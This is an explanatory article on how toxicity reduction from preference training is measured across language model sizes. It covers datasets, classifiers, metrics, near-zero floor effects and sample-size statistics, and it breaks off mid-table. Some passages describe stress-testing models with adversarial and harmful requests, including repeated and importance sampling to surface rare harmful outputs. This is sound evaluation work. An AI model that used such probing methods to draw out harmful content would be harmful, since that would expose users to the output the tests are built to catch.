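# Measuring toxicity reduction across language model sizes: rates near zero, changing classifiers and refusals

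## How is toxicity reduction measured across model sizes?

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models on large collections of web pages, which include insults, threats and hate speech, and the models can reproduce similar language, which researchers call toxic. Most developers train their models further before release, partly to make them less offensive, and report how far toxicity falls as a result. They often release a model in several sizes, which raises the question of whether toxicity falls more or less in the bigger ones. Answering it requires at least four measurements, each of which depends on choices about prompts, sampling and scoring.

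### Base models, preference-trained models and model families

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not trained further. It continues a prompt in whatever way its training data make probable. A preference-trained model is a base model trained further on judgements about which answers are better.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into a preference-trained model called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to produce an instruction-tuned model. Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores an answer to a prompt by predicting how well people would like it. Finally,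 the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers with higher predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the instruction-tuned version. The whole process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

RLHF can prioritize goals other than low toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training data, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. By contrast, Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes adding adversarial prompts, written to provoke unsafe answers, and training a separate reward model for safety. Two developers may therefore both report "the effect of RLHF on toxicity" after training for different goals.

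Model size means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. OpenAI trained InstructGPT at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and Meta reported Llama 2 results at 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion (written 7B, 13B and so on). Within such a family the architecture and training recipe stay roughly constant, so researchers can attribute a difference to size. Comparing a small model from one developer with a large model from another doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in other ways.

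### From prompt to score

Most studies follow a procedure that *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced for base models. The researcher chooses a set of prompts, generates one or more outputs for each, runs every output through a scorer, applies a threshold that separates toxic from non-toxic, and combines the results into a single figure.

The prompts in Gehman and colleagues' dataset, also called RealToxicityPrompts, come from English web pages to which Reddit users had linked. Toxic sentences are rare in ordinary web text, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The team instead scored sentences for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, about 100,000 in all; the catalogue of the software library TensorFlow lists 99,442 in the released version. They cut each sentence in half, kept the first half as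 the prompt, and scored the halves separately. Although half of the full sentences had scored 0.5 or more, only 21,744 of the prompts did, because the offensive part of a sentence usually sits in one half. Studies generally report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. (These counts rest on scores from 2020, and later versions of the scorer give different ones.)

A toxicity rate measured on this dataset is useful for comparing models under the same mild provocation. It does not estimate how often users see toxic output, because the dataset contains far more toxic material than ordinary text does.

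ToxiGen, the other widely used dataset, concerns prejudice against particular groups. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to produce its 274,186 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups, nearly all of them free of slurs and swearwords. Evaluators prompt a model with text from the dataset and measure whether the continuation is hateful. *Llama 2* used a revised version that leaves out prompts for which annotators disagreed about the target group.

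Studies that name the same dataset can use different generation settings. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They used nucleus sampling, drawing each token at random from the smallest set of candidates that together held 90% of the probability. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier model family, took one output per prompt and always chose the most probable next token. *Llama 2* used nucleus sampling but set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1, so the outputs stayed close to the most probable ones. A model that produces toxic text once in fifty attempts may well do so at least once in 25 random samples but never in its most probable answer.

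People cannot label this much output, so an automatic scorer does. Perspective API (Perspective from here on), a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw will close Perspective at the end of 2026.

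Researchers usually score responses to ToxiGen prompts with ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a version of the open language model RoBERTa fine-tuned on the ToxiGen statements. They can download it and run it on their own machines. The *Llama 2* figures come from this classifier.

A threshold, most often 0.5, then turns scores into labels. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, noticed that the RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic while its code does not. A more serious problem is how to interpret the score. Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real body of text. If they are right,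 0.5 is a conventional cutoff and the resulting percentage has no special significance, but it can still be used to compare models if the same cutoff applies to all of them.

### Three metrics, and one small example

Suppose a researcher generates *k* outputs for each of *n* prompts. Let sᵢⱼ be the toxicity score of output *j* to prompt *i*, and let tᵢⱼ be 1 if that score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Researchers commonly summarize these scores in three ways.

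The toxicity rate, which some papers call the toxic fraction, is the share of all outputs that the scorer labels toxic:

toxicity rate = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢⱼ

Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among the *k* outputs to each prompt and averages these maxima over prompts:

expected maximum toxicity = (1 / n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic output among the *k*:

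toxicity probability = (1 / n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ tᵢⱼ

The following scores are invented, for three prompts with four outputs each.

| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Highest score | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0 |

Three of the twelve outputs exceed 0.5, so the toxicity rate is 3/12, or 25%. Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.81 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.51. Two of the three prompts produced at least one toxic output, so the toxicity probability is 2/3, or 67%. Some papers instead report the average of all the scores, which is 0.24 here.

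All four numbers describe the same twelve outputs, but they are not interchangeable, and two of them depend on *k*, the number of outputs per prompt. If each output has an independent 2% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is 1 − 0.98⁵, about 10%, with five outputs per prompt and 1 − 0.98²⁵, about 40%, with 25. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with *k*, while the toxicity rate stays at 2% on average. Studies use different values of *k*. HELM, a widely used public benchmark of language models, generates five outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, and Gehman and colleagues generated 25. When a study takes one output per prompt, as *LLaMA* did, the toxicity rate equals the toxicity probability, and expected maximum toxicity equals the average score.

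### The quantity a size comparison estimates

Let B(N) be the toxicity of the base model with N parameters, on whichever metric the researcher has chosen, and P(N) the toxicity of the preference-trained model built from it. The reduction at that size is

D(N) = B(N) − P(N)

and the effect of size on the reduction is

D(large) − D(small).

Both subtractions are needed, since a large preference-trained model may be less toxic than a small one only because its base model was less toxic, and not because training reduced toxicity more. In *Llama 2*, the base models' toxicity rates range from 21.19% at 34B to 26.10% at 13B.

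Many published results include only part of the data the formula requires. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on ToxiGen prompts and found toxic ratios of 33.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 39.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Its comparison includes no base models, so the 5.8-point difference does not measure reduction. The difference is also weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the two Llamas differ in version as well as size. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) includes both base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, but only at 8B.

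Ouyang and colleagues measured base and trained models at three sizes. They drew 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly over the range of prompt toxicity, and reported average Perspective scores with no added instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be biased. The reductions below are GPT-3's score minus InstructGPT's, so a negative number means that the trained model was more toxic.

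| Condition | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.000 | 0.002 | −0.003 |
| Respectful | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Biased | −0.013 | −0.251 | −0.115 |

When the prompt gave no instruction, training barely reduced toxicity at any size. When the prompt asked for respect, the reduction was only 0.005 larger at 175B than at 1.3B, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was smallest at 6B. When the prompt asked for bias, training made the models more toxic, and much more so at 6B and 175B than at 1.3B. A plausible explanation is that the larger models had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. The effect of size on toxicity reduction in this family therefore depends on what the prompt asks for.

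The measured reduction also depends on which trained model's score is used in the subtraction. With no added instruction, the versions fine-tuned only on the contractors' examples scored lower for toxicity than InstructGPT at all three sizes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that these models might be producing very short or degenerate text, in which case the lower scores would not be good evidence that they are safer.

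Researchers must also choose whether to express a reduction in percentage points or as a proportion of the base rate, and the two measures can rank results in opposite orders. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* found that on toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 98.75% in the base Llama 3.1 8B to 62.79% in the instruction-tuned version, a drop of 36 points, or 36% of the starting value. On non-toxic prompts it fell from 20.33% to 2.58%, a drop of 18 points, or 87% of the starting value. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared the same two models with a different test and found that 7.8% and 4.1% of outputs were toxic, a drop of under 4 points, or 47% of the starting value. The two measures can also disagree when researchers compare model sizes with different base rates, so anyone claiming that larger models "improve more"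 needs to state which measure they used.

Sampling error accumulates too, because the size effect combines four estimates. If two base models have true toxicity rates of 20% and two preference-trained models have rates of 5%, each measured on 1,000 independent outputs, the standard error of D(large) − D(small) is about 2 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is about 4. A study of that size could not be used to distinguish a reduction of 15 points from one of 17. Giving all four models the same prompts usually narrows the margin, while drawing many outputs from few prompts widens it, because outputs to the same prompt tend to be similar.

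More data will shrink this random error, but it won't fix four other problems that can create, hide or reverse a size trend. First, toxicity rates may be so close to zero that differences between models disappear. This is a real possibility, since *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found low toxicity scores for most of the models it tested. Second, the scorer may change between measurements, so that the same text receives a different score. Third, two scorers may define toxicity differently, or detect it with different success, and so give conflicting results about which model improved more. Fourth, a model may refuse to answer, which usually counts as non-toxic even though it doesn't show how toxic an answer would have been.

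## What does a toxicity rate near zero say about model size?

When every model in a comparison has a toxicity rate at or near zero, the test no longer shows differences between them, even if they exist. Researchers call this a floor effect. It matters for size comparisons because preference training can bring a whole family of models near zero, and the measured reductions then depend almost entirely on each base model's toxicity rate.

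*Llama 2* contains a clear example, although its models date from 2023. Meta gave ToxiGen prompts to the base models and to the preference-trained versions, Llama 2-Chat, and counted the outputs that ToxiGen-RoBERTa labelled toxic. The first two rows of the table are Meta's figures, and the other three are calculated from them.

| | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rate, base model | 21.25% | 26.10% | 21.19% | 24.60% |
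| Toxicity rate, chat model | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 21.25 | 26.10 | 21.17 | 24.59 |
| Relative reduction | 100% | 100% | 99.91% | 99.96% |
| Reduction in log odds | undefined | undefined | 7.20 | 8.09 |

### Percentage points repeat the base rates

In percentage points, toxicity fell most at 13B, followed by 70B, 7B and 34B. The base models' toxicity rates have the same order. The chat models' rates are all 0.02% or less, so the reduction D(N) is almost equal to the base rate B(N). The reduction is 3.34 points larger at 70B than at 7B, but this difference comes from the base models, whose rates differ by 3.35 points.

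The base models' toxicity rates don't follow size either, since they rise, fall and rise again as the models get larger. *Llama 2* suggests that the higher rates at 13B and 70B may come from a larger pretraining dataset or a different mix of data. Meta also tested four base models from the previous Llama generation. Their rates stayed between 21.77% and 23.08%, and the largest model had the lowest rate.

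### Relative reductions depend on about three outputs

Relative reductions rank the sizes differently. The 7B and 13B models tie at 100%, and the two larger models are slightly lower. All four reductions fall within 0.09 percentage points of each other, so whether they suggest that preference training works better on small models depends on how many toxic outputs produced the difference.

*Llama 2* doesn't report the number of prompts. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023) cut about 10,000 human-labelled statements down to 6,541 to create the revised ToxiGen set that Meta used. Meta's percentages don't seem to match that total, but they are broken down by 13 groups, whose likely sizes can be worked out. For instance, every percentage in the column for prompts about Asian people corresponds to a whole number of outputs out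 of 883. The same method gives 591 outputs for people with physical disabilities, 641 for women, and about 7,590 for all the groups together. These totals are inferred from rounded percentages, and Meta has not confirmed them.

The 34B chat model has a rate above zero for only two groups: 0.11% for Asian people and 0.17% for people with physical disabilities. One toxic output in 883 is 0.11%, and one in 591 is 0.17%, so the model probably produced two toxic outputs in all. The 70B chat model's only rate above zero is 0.16%, for women, which is one output in 641. (Meta's overall rates match the simple average of the 13 group rates, which is why two toxic outputs appear as 0.02% and not as 0.03%.)

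The ranking by relative reduction therefore appears to depend on three outputs. One toxic output from the 7B chat model would have lowered its relative reduction to about 99.94%, in the same range as the larger models. Chance could also easily produce this pattern. If all four chat models had the same true toxicity rate, each toxic output would have an even chance of coming from one of the two larger models, and all three would come from those two models one time in eight.

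### Log odds have no value at zero

The odds of a toxic output are the toxicity rate divided by the rate of non-toxic outputs, or p / (1 − p). The reduction in log odds is the difference between the natural logarithms of the odds before and after training:

reduction in log odds = ln[B / (1 − B)] − ln[P / (1 − P)]

This measure is useful for comparing models with different starting toxicity rates because it depends on how many times smaller the odds become. A fall from 20% to 2% counts as 2.5 and a fall from 2% to 0.2% as 2.3, even though the first fall is ten times larger in percentage points. Unlike the other two measures, it has no maximum.

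However, the measure is undefined for the 7B and 13B models, because a rate of exactly zero gives odds of zero, and zero has no logarithm. The 70B figure is imprecise, because a published rate of 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, so the reduction could be anywhere from 7.7 to 8.8.

Analysts often avoid the problem by adding a small constant, usually one half, to the numbers of toxic and non-toxic outputs. With 7,590 outputs per model, this gives reductions of 8.3, 8.6, 6.7 and 7.4 from the smallest model to the largest. Adding one tenth instead gives 9.9, 10.2, 6.9 and 7.7. The gap between 7B and 34B grows from 1.6 to about 3, although the outputs are the same. Any such size trend would depend heavily on the choice of constant.

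### What can zero toxic outputs rule out?

A model that produces no toxic outputs in a test may still have a true toxicity rate above zero. Suppose the true rate is p and a researcher scores n independent outputs. The probability that none of them is toxic is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

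n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is well known in medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients. For a model with no toxic outputs in 10,000, the upper limit is 0.03%. With none in 1,000 it is 0.3%, and with none in 100 it is 3%. (The rule places the whole 5% above the limit. A two-sided 95% interval places only 2.5% there, and its upper end is about 3.7 / n.)

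If Meta scored about 7,590 outputs per model, the upper limit is 0.04% for the 7B and 13B chat models, about 0.06% for the 70B model, with one toxic output, and about 0.08% for the 34B model, with two.

All four figures are probably too low, because the rule assumes independent outputs. Many ToxiGen prompts about the same group resemble one another, so 7,590 outputs provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Meta sampled at a low temperature, so the limits may not hold at settings that produce more varied text.

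An analyst should also use the same kind of estimate for every model. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons become incoherent when people apply the rule of three to some options and other methods to the rest. Comparing the 7B chat model's upper limit of 0.04% with the 70B model's observed rate of 0.01% would make the 7B model look four times as toxic, even though it produced fewer toxic outputs.

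Some statisticians object to relying on upper limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that these cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. It recommends a Bayesian analysis, which combines the new data with a prior distribution that describes which rates the analyst considered plausible beforehand. The paper favours priors that contain real information, because different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. For zero toxic outputs in 7,590, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of about 0.04%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 0.025%.

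That approach works well when relevant earlier evidence exists, but the evidence for Llama 2-Chat would have been hard to use. *Llama 2* reports toxicity rates of 7.89% for Falcon-instruct 7B and 16.33% for MPT-instruct 7B, two other instruction-tuned models of the period, and 0.20% for ChatGPT. Analysts could reasonably base very different priors on those three rates. The rule of three is cruder, but readers can check it without agreeing on a prior.

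### Nearly clean does not mean equally clean

The Llama 2 figures support the claim that all four chat models are nearly free of toxicity on this test. All the upper limits are below 0.1%, so any difference between the sizes is probably less than a tenth of a percentage point. *Llama 2* similarly describes toxicity as effectively 0% at all sizes.

Size may still affect the chat models' toxicity, because a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point can be large in relative terms. If the 7B chat model were 19 times as toxic as the 70B one, and the two produced a single toxic output between them, that output would still come from the 70B model one time in twenty. Meta observed none at 7B and probably one at 70B, which is only borderline evidence against even a 19-fold difference. The result also sets no upper limit on how many times as toxic the 70B model could be, because the true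 rate at 7B could be zero.

Researchers who study benchmarks call this problem saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the best observed result. It uses the term stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that result. Two models tied at a toxicity rate of 35% would be an example of stagnation, and the test could still detect an improvement in one of them, which it can't do once both rates are zero.

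A low percentage alone doesn't establish that a test has reached this point. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against using a fixed score as the criterion, and points out that small gaps near the end of a scale may be no larger than the effects of sampling error, prompt choice or minor differences in procedure. ChatGPT's result in *Llama 2* shows why a fixed cutoff would mislead. Its rate was only 0.20%, but the group percentages imply about 15 toxic outputs, compared with none from the 7B chat model. If the two models had the same true rate, all 15 would come from ChatGPT about once in 33,000 comparisons. The test can therefore separate the two models, at least on ToxiGen-RoBERTa's labels. It can't separate the sizes of Llama 2-Chat, because with counts as low as two or one, a few classifier mistakes could account for the entire difference.

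### When is a rate near zero a good enough answer?

Developers can fairly reply that safety training is supposed to produce a rate near zero. Llama 2-Chat seems to have succeeded on this test, because the same prompts drew toxic outputs from Falcon-instruct and MPT-instruct, and they drew them from the Llama 2 base models more than a fifth of the time.

This may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether a model meets a standard. Suppose a company wants a toxicity rate below 0.1% on prompts like these. The upper limits for all four chat models are below 0.1%, so the company can choose a size based on cost and quality. It doesn't need to know which model is least toxic, as long as its standard is strict enough for its purposes and its users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

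Either condition can fail. At very high volumes, small differences in rates become large differences in the number of toxic outputs. Over ten million prompts of this kind, a model with a true rate of 0.04% would produce 4,000 toxic outputs, and one with a rate of 0.002% would produce 200. The result for the 7B chat model is compatible with both rates.

A model with a toxicity rate near zero on one test can also produce unsafe output much more often when given other prompts. Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts and asked people to judge the answers. They found safety violations in about 4% of the 34B chat model's answers, compared with a ToxiGen toxicity rate of 0.02%. The two figures measure different things, because the violations included criminal and unqualified advice as well as hateful content.

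A model's toxicity rate on the same prompts can change with the task. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) used the 6,541 ToxiGen statements to test Llama 2-Chat 7B and four other chat models. The models first responded to the statements and then summarized the same material. With the hateful statements, all five models produced more outputs labelled harmful when summarizing than when responding. For every output that changed from harmful to harmless, more than five changed in the other direction. A summary may simply repeat a statement's hateful content, so this is not strong evidence that the models were expressing more hatred of their own. But it does mean that a low rate in one task is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

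The Llama 2-Chat toxicity rates are too low to show whether preference training works better on larger models. Only harder prompts or much larger samples could reveal a difference.

### Do newer models still cluster near zero?

Models from 2025 and 2026 score near zero on some standard toxicity tests but not on others. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, is an example. *Apertus* (2025) reports results on a sample of RealToxicityPrompts, scored by Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The instruction-trained 8B and 70B models both scored 0.2, presumably a percentage, so this test alone shows no difference between the two sizes. On ToxiGen, where higher is better, the 8B model scored 80.2 and the 70B model 70.3.

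These ToxiGen scores are not toxicity rates, and subtracting them from 100 would not make them comparable with Meta's figures. Some evaluation software uses ToxiGen to test whether a model can recognise hateful statements, which is different from avoiding them in its own writing. Still, the scores are far enough from both ends of the scale to allow a comparison across model sizes, which Llama 2's near-zero rates prevent. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives scores for base models from both generations of the family and for trained models from the second.

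| Model | Base score | Trained score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 52.2 | 80.2 | 28.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 44.1 | 70.3 | 26.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 42.7 | 81.7 | 39.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 47.2 | 86.8 | 39.6 |

In the first generation, the smaller model improved by 1.8 points more than the larger one, and in the second, the larger model improved by 0.6 points more. Neither difference suggests a strong effect of size. The base and trained scores come from separate evaluations, which may have used different settings, so differences this small are weak evidence.

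*Apertus 1.5* also reports scores after successive stages of training. The 70B model led the 8B model by 23.9 points after fine-tuning on example answers, 10.5 after reinforcement learning and 4.9 after preference training. The gap also shrank in log odds, from 1.10 to 0.63 and then 0.37. Log odds stretch out differences near the ends of a scale, so this suggests that the gap narrowed because the smaller model was catching up on this test, not just because both models were nearing the maximum score of 100.

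Some developers still use ToxiGen but score it differently, so the ToxiGen numbers in two reports may not measure the same thing. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes it among the safety tests held back from development and reports refusal accuracy, so a higher score means the model resisted more of the prompts. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) keeps the default RoBERTa classifier, partly to allow comparison with Llama 2.

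In recent studies, slightly older instruction-tuned models also had toxicity rates well above zero on some standard tests. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* measured toxic ratios of 37.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and 38.3% for Llama 3 8B on ToxiGen prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* found that Mistral 7B had a toxicity probability of 4.67% on non-toxic prompts and 79.26% on toxic ones. These studies used different prompts, settings and scorers from Meta's, so their higher numbers don't show that models became more toxic after 2023.

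Differences between model sizes sometimes appear when toxicity rates are clearly above zero. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluations, describes results from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection of 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages. Toxicity increased with model size within the same family, and instruction-tuned and preference-trained models were less toxic than base models. The increase with size does not show whether training reduced toxicity more in the larger models.

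## How can differences hidden near zero be measured?

When toxicity rates are near zero, researchers can look for hidden differences by scoring more outputs, sampling each prompt repeatedly, comparing scores instead of labels, choosing harder prompts or asking people to judge the answers. Scoring more outputs only makes the same measurement more precise, while the other methods also change what the comparison measures.

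### Scoring more outputs

Suppose two models have true toxicity rates p₁ and p₂, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of finding the difference statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The number of independent outputs needed from each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, which statisticians call power. The table applies this formula to pairs of models in which one is twice as toxic as the other.

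| True toxicity rates | Outputs needed per model | Expected toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 39 and 20 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.02% and 0.01% | 235,000 | 47 and 24 |

The last row uses the rates Meta published for the 34B and 70B versions of Llama 2-Chat. Telling those rates apart would take about 31 times as many outputs as Meta appears to have scored. The number of toxic outputs needed hardly changes from row to row, so a researcher can plan a test by estimating how many outputs would yield 60 or 70 toxic ones.

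A test with no toxic outputs does little to separate two low rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares true rates of 0.1% and 0.05% for a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output. That result is 77% as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely favours the lower. By the same method, favouring 0.01% over 0.02% by a factor of 20 would take about 30,000 outputs, none of them toxic. Even if a model's true rate were 0.01%, only about one in twenty tests of that size would produce no toxic outputs.

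Many evaluation programs calculate a margin of error from the variation among outputs, but there is no variation when every output is non-toxic. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that two common methods then give an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals for comparing two models on small datasets, and describes Fisher's exact test as the standard basis for intervals on the odds ratio. With equal numbers of outputs, that test finds a significant difference from a model with no toxic outputs only when the other model has at least six. The 34B chat model probably had two, which is too few for the test to distinguish it from a model with none.

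The calculations so far assume that outputs are independent. *KinyaMed* (2026) plans an evaluation set from a small stock of seed phrases. It warns that items from the same seed are correlated, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of items. The same applies to ToxiGen, whose prompts resemble one another, and running Meta's set 31 times would produce 235,000 outputs but no new prompts.

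Giving both models the same prompts helps detect small differences, because some prompts are harder for every model and comparing the models prompt by prompt can cancel out that shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a sample-size formula for this paired design, including cases with several answers per question. Extra answers reduce the random variation within each prompt, but only more prompts can reduce the uncertainty about whether the chosen prompts favour one model.

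Comparing reductions in percentage points would not work even with a very large sample. With base rates near 20% and 235,000 outputs per model, the difference between two base models has a standard error of about 0.12 points, 12 times the 0.01-point difference between the chat models. Log odds are more suitable because halving a very low rate changes them by 0.69, while sampling error in the two base models contributes less than 0.01.

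### Sampling each prompt many times

A researcher can also generate many outputs per prompt and report toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic output. A 0.1% chance per output becomes 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%, over 25 independent outputs. The larger percentage is easier to see, but it contains no more information than the 25 outputs. It also differs from the toxicity rate per output because a prompt with one toxic output counts the same as a prompt with 25.

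Real prompts usually differ in how likely they are to produce toxic text. Suppose 1% of prompts have a 10% chance per output and the rest have none. The toxicity rate is still 0.1%, but the toxicity probability over 25 outputs is only 0.9%. If instead one prompt in a thousand always produces toxic text and the rest never do, the toxicity probability stays at 0.1% for any number of outputs. Two models with identical toxicity rates can therefore have very different toxicity probabilities.

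Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this unevenness to forecast risk. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing an unwanted output and found that much of the risk often came from the prompts with the highest probabilities. They then used how those highest values grew with the number of prompts to predict behaviour in much larger sets. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This accuracy could be useful to a company planning a release, but it is far too coarse to detect a twofold difference between model sizes.

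Repeated sampling can expose large differences that single outputs miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five instruction-tuned models. They compared one output per request, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, with 10,000 outputs sampled at a temperature of 1.0. A judge model classified the answers as harmful or not, so the results concern harmful assistance in general, not toxicity.

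| Model | Harmful single output | At least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one output per request, four of the models are within 1.3 percentage points of one another, having given harmful answers to five, five, three and one requests. With 10,000 outputs per request, the same models are up to 56 points apart. The order can also change, as when Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B with one output per request, but to more with 1,000. Too many outputs can push rates close to 100%, as with Llama 3.2 1B, leaving almost no room to measure an increase.

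Angell and colleagues changed both the temperature and the number of outputs, and both matter. At temperature T, the model raises the probability of each candidate next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At 0.1, the setting in Meta's Llama 2 tests, the power is 10. If two candidates have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the second falls to about 1.7%. If they start at 90% and 10%, the second falls to about one in 3.5 billion.

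Meta also used nucleus sampling with a 90% cutoff, which would usually remove the less probable candidate in both examples. Drawing 25 outputs at these settings would mostly produce near-copies of the same answer. A higher temperature shows more of what the model can write, but the result then applies only to that temperature. Researchers should use the settings users have if they want to know what users will see, and the same settings for every model size if they want to compare sizes.

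Drawing thousands of outputs for every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They sampled from a modified version of the model that produced harmful outputs more often, then weighted each output to correct for the modification:

estimated probability = (1 / k) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of output xᵢ under the original model, q(xᵢ) is its probability under the modified one, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A harmful output that is 1,000 times as probable under the modified model as under the original counts as one thousandth of an output. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%.

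This is the most promising way to measure the gap between models like the Llama 2-Chat sizes without hundreds of thousands of outputs, though nobody seems to have used it for this. It requires access to the model's weights, which are available for Meta's open models, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimates. It also doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. When Angell and colleagues reworded each request 25 times without changing its meaning, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes shifted by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be little help in predicting the probability for another.

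### Comparing scores instead of labels

With a threshold of 0.5, outputs that score 0.02 and 0.49 count as equally non-toxic. Averaging the scores keeps that difference, so every output contributes to the comparison, not just the few above the threshold.

Comparing average scores can require far fewer outputs than comparing the rates at which scores exceed a threshold. If two models have average scores of 0.06 and 0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, a researcher would need only about 400 outputs per model to detect the difference with 80% power, even if neither model ever produced an output scoring above 0.5.

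Differences between low scores are hard to interpret because the scores may depend more on an answer's topic or style than on how toxic it is. An answer that objects to a prejudice has to mention it, so it may score higher than a bland answer about something else. A larger model that discusses the prompt in more detail could then appear more toxic than a smaller model that changes the subject.

Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of this in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They tested several models on two sets of prompts with similar levels of toxicity, one made from ToxiGen statements and the other a harder collection of their own. They used Perspective to score the responses for toxicity and five related attributes, and their results appear to be average scores multiplied by 100.

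| Average toxicity score | ToxiGen prompts | Harder prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 5.3 | 24.4 |
| Orca 2 7B | 8.3 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 11.8 | 23.0 |

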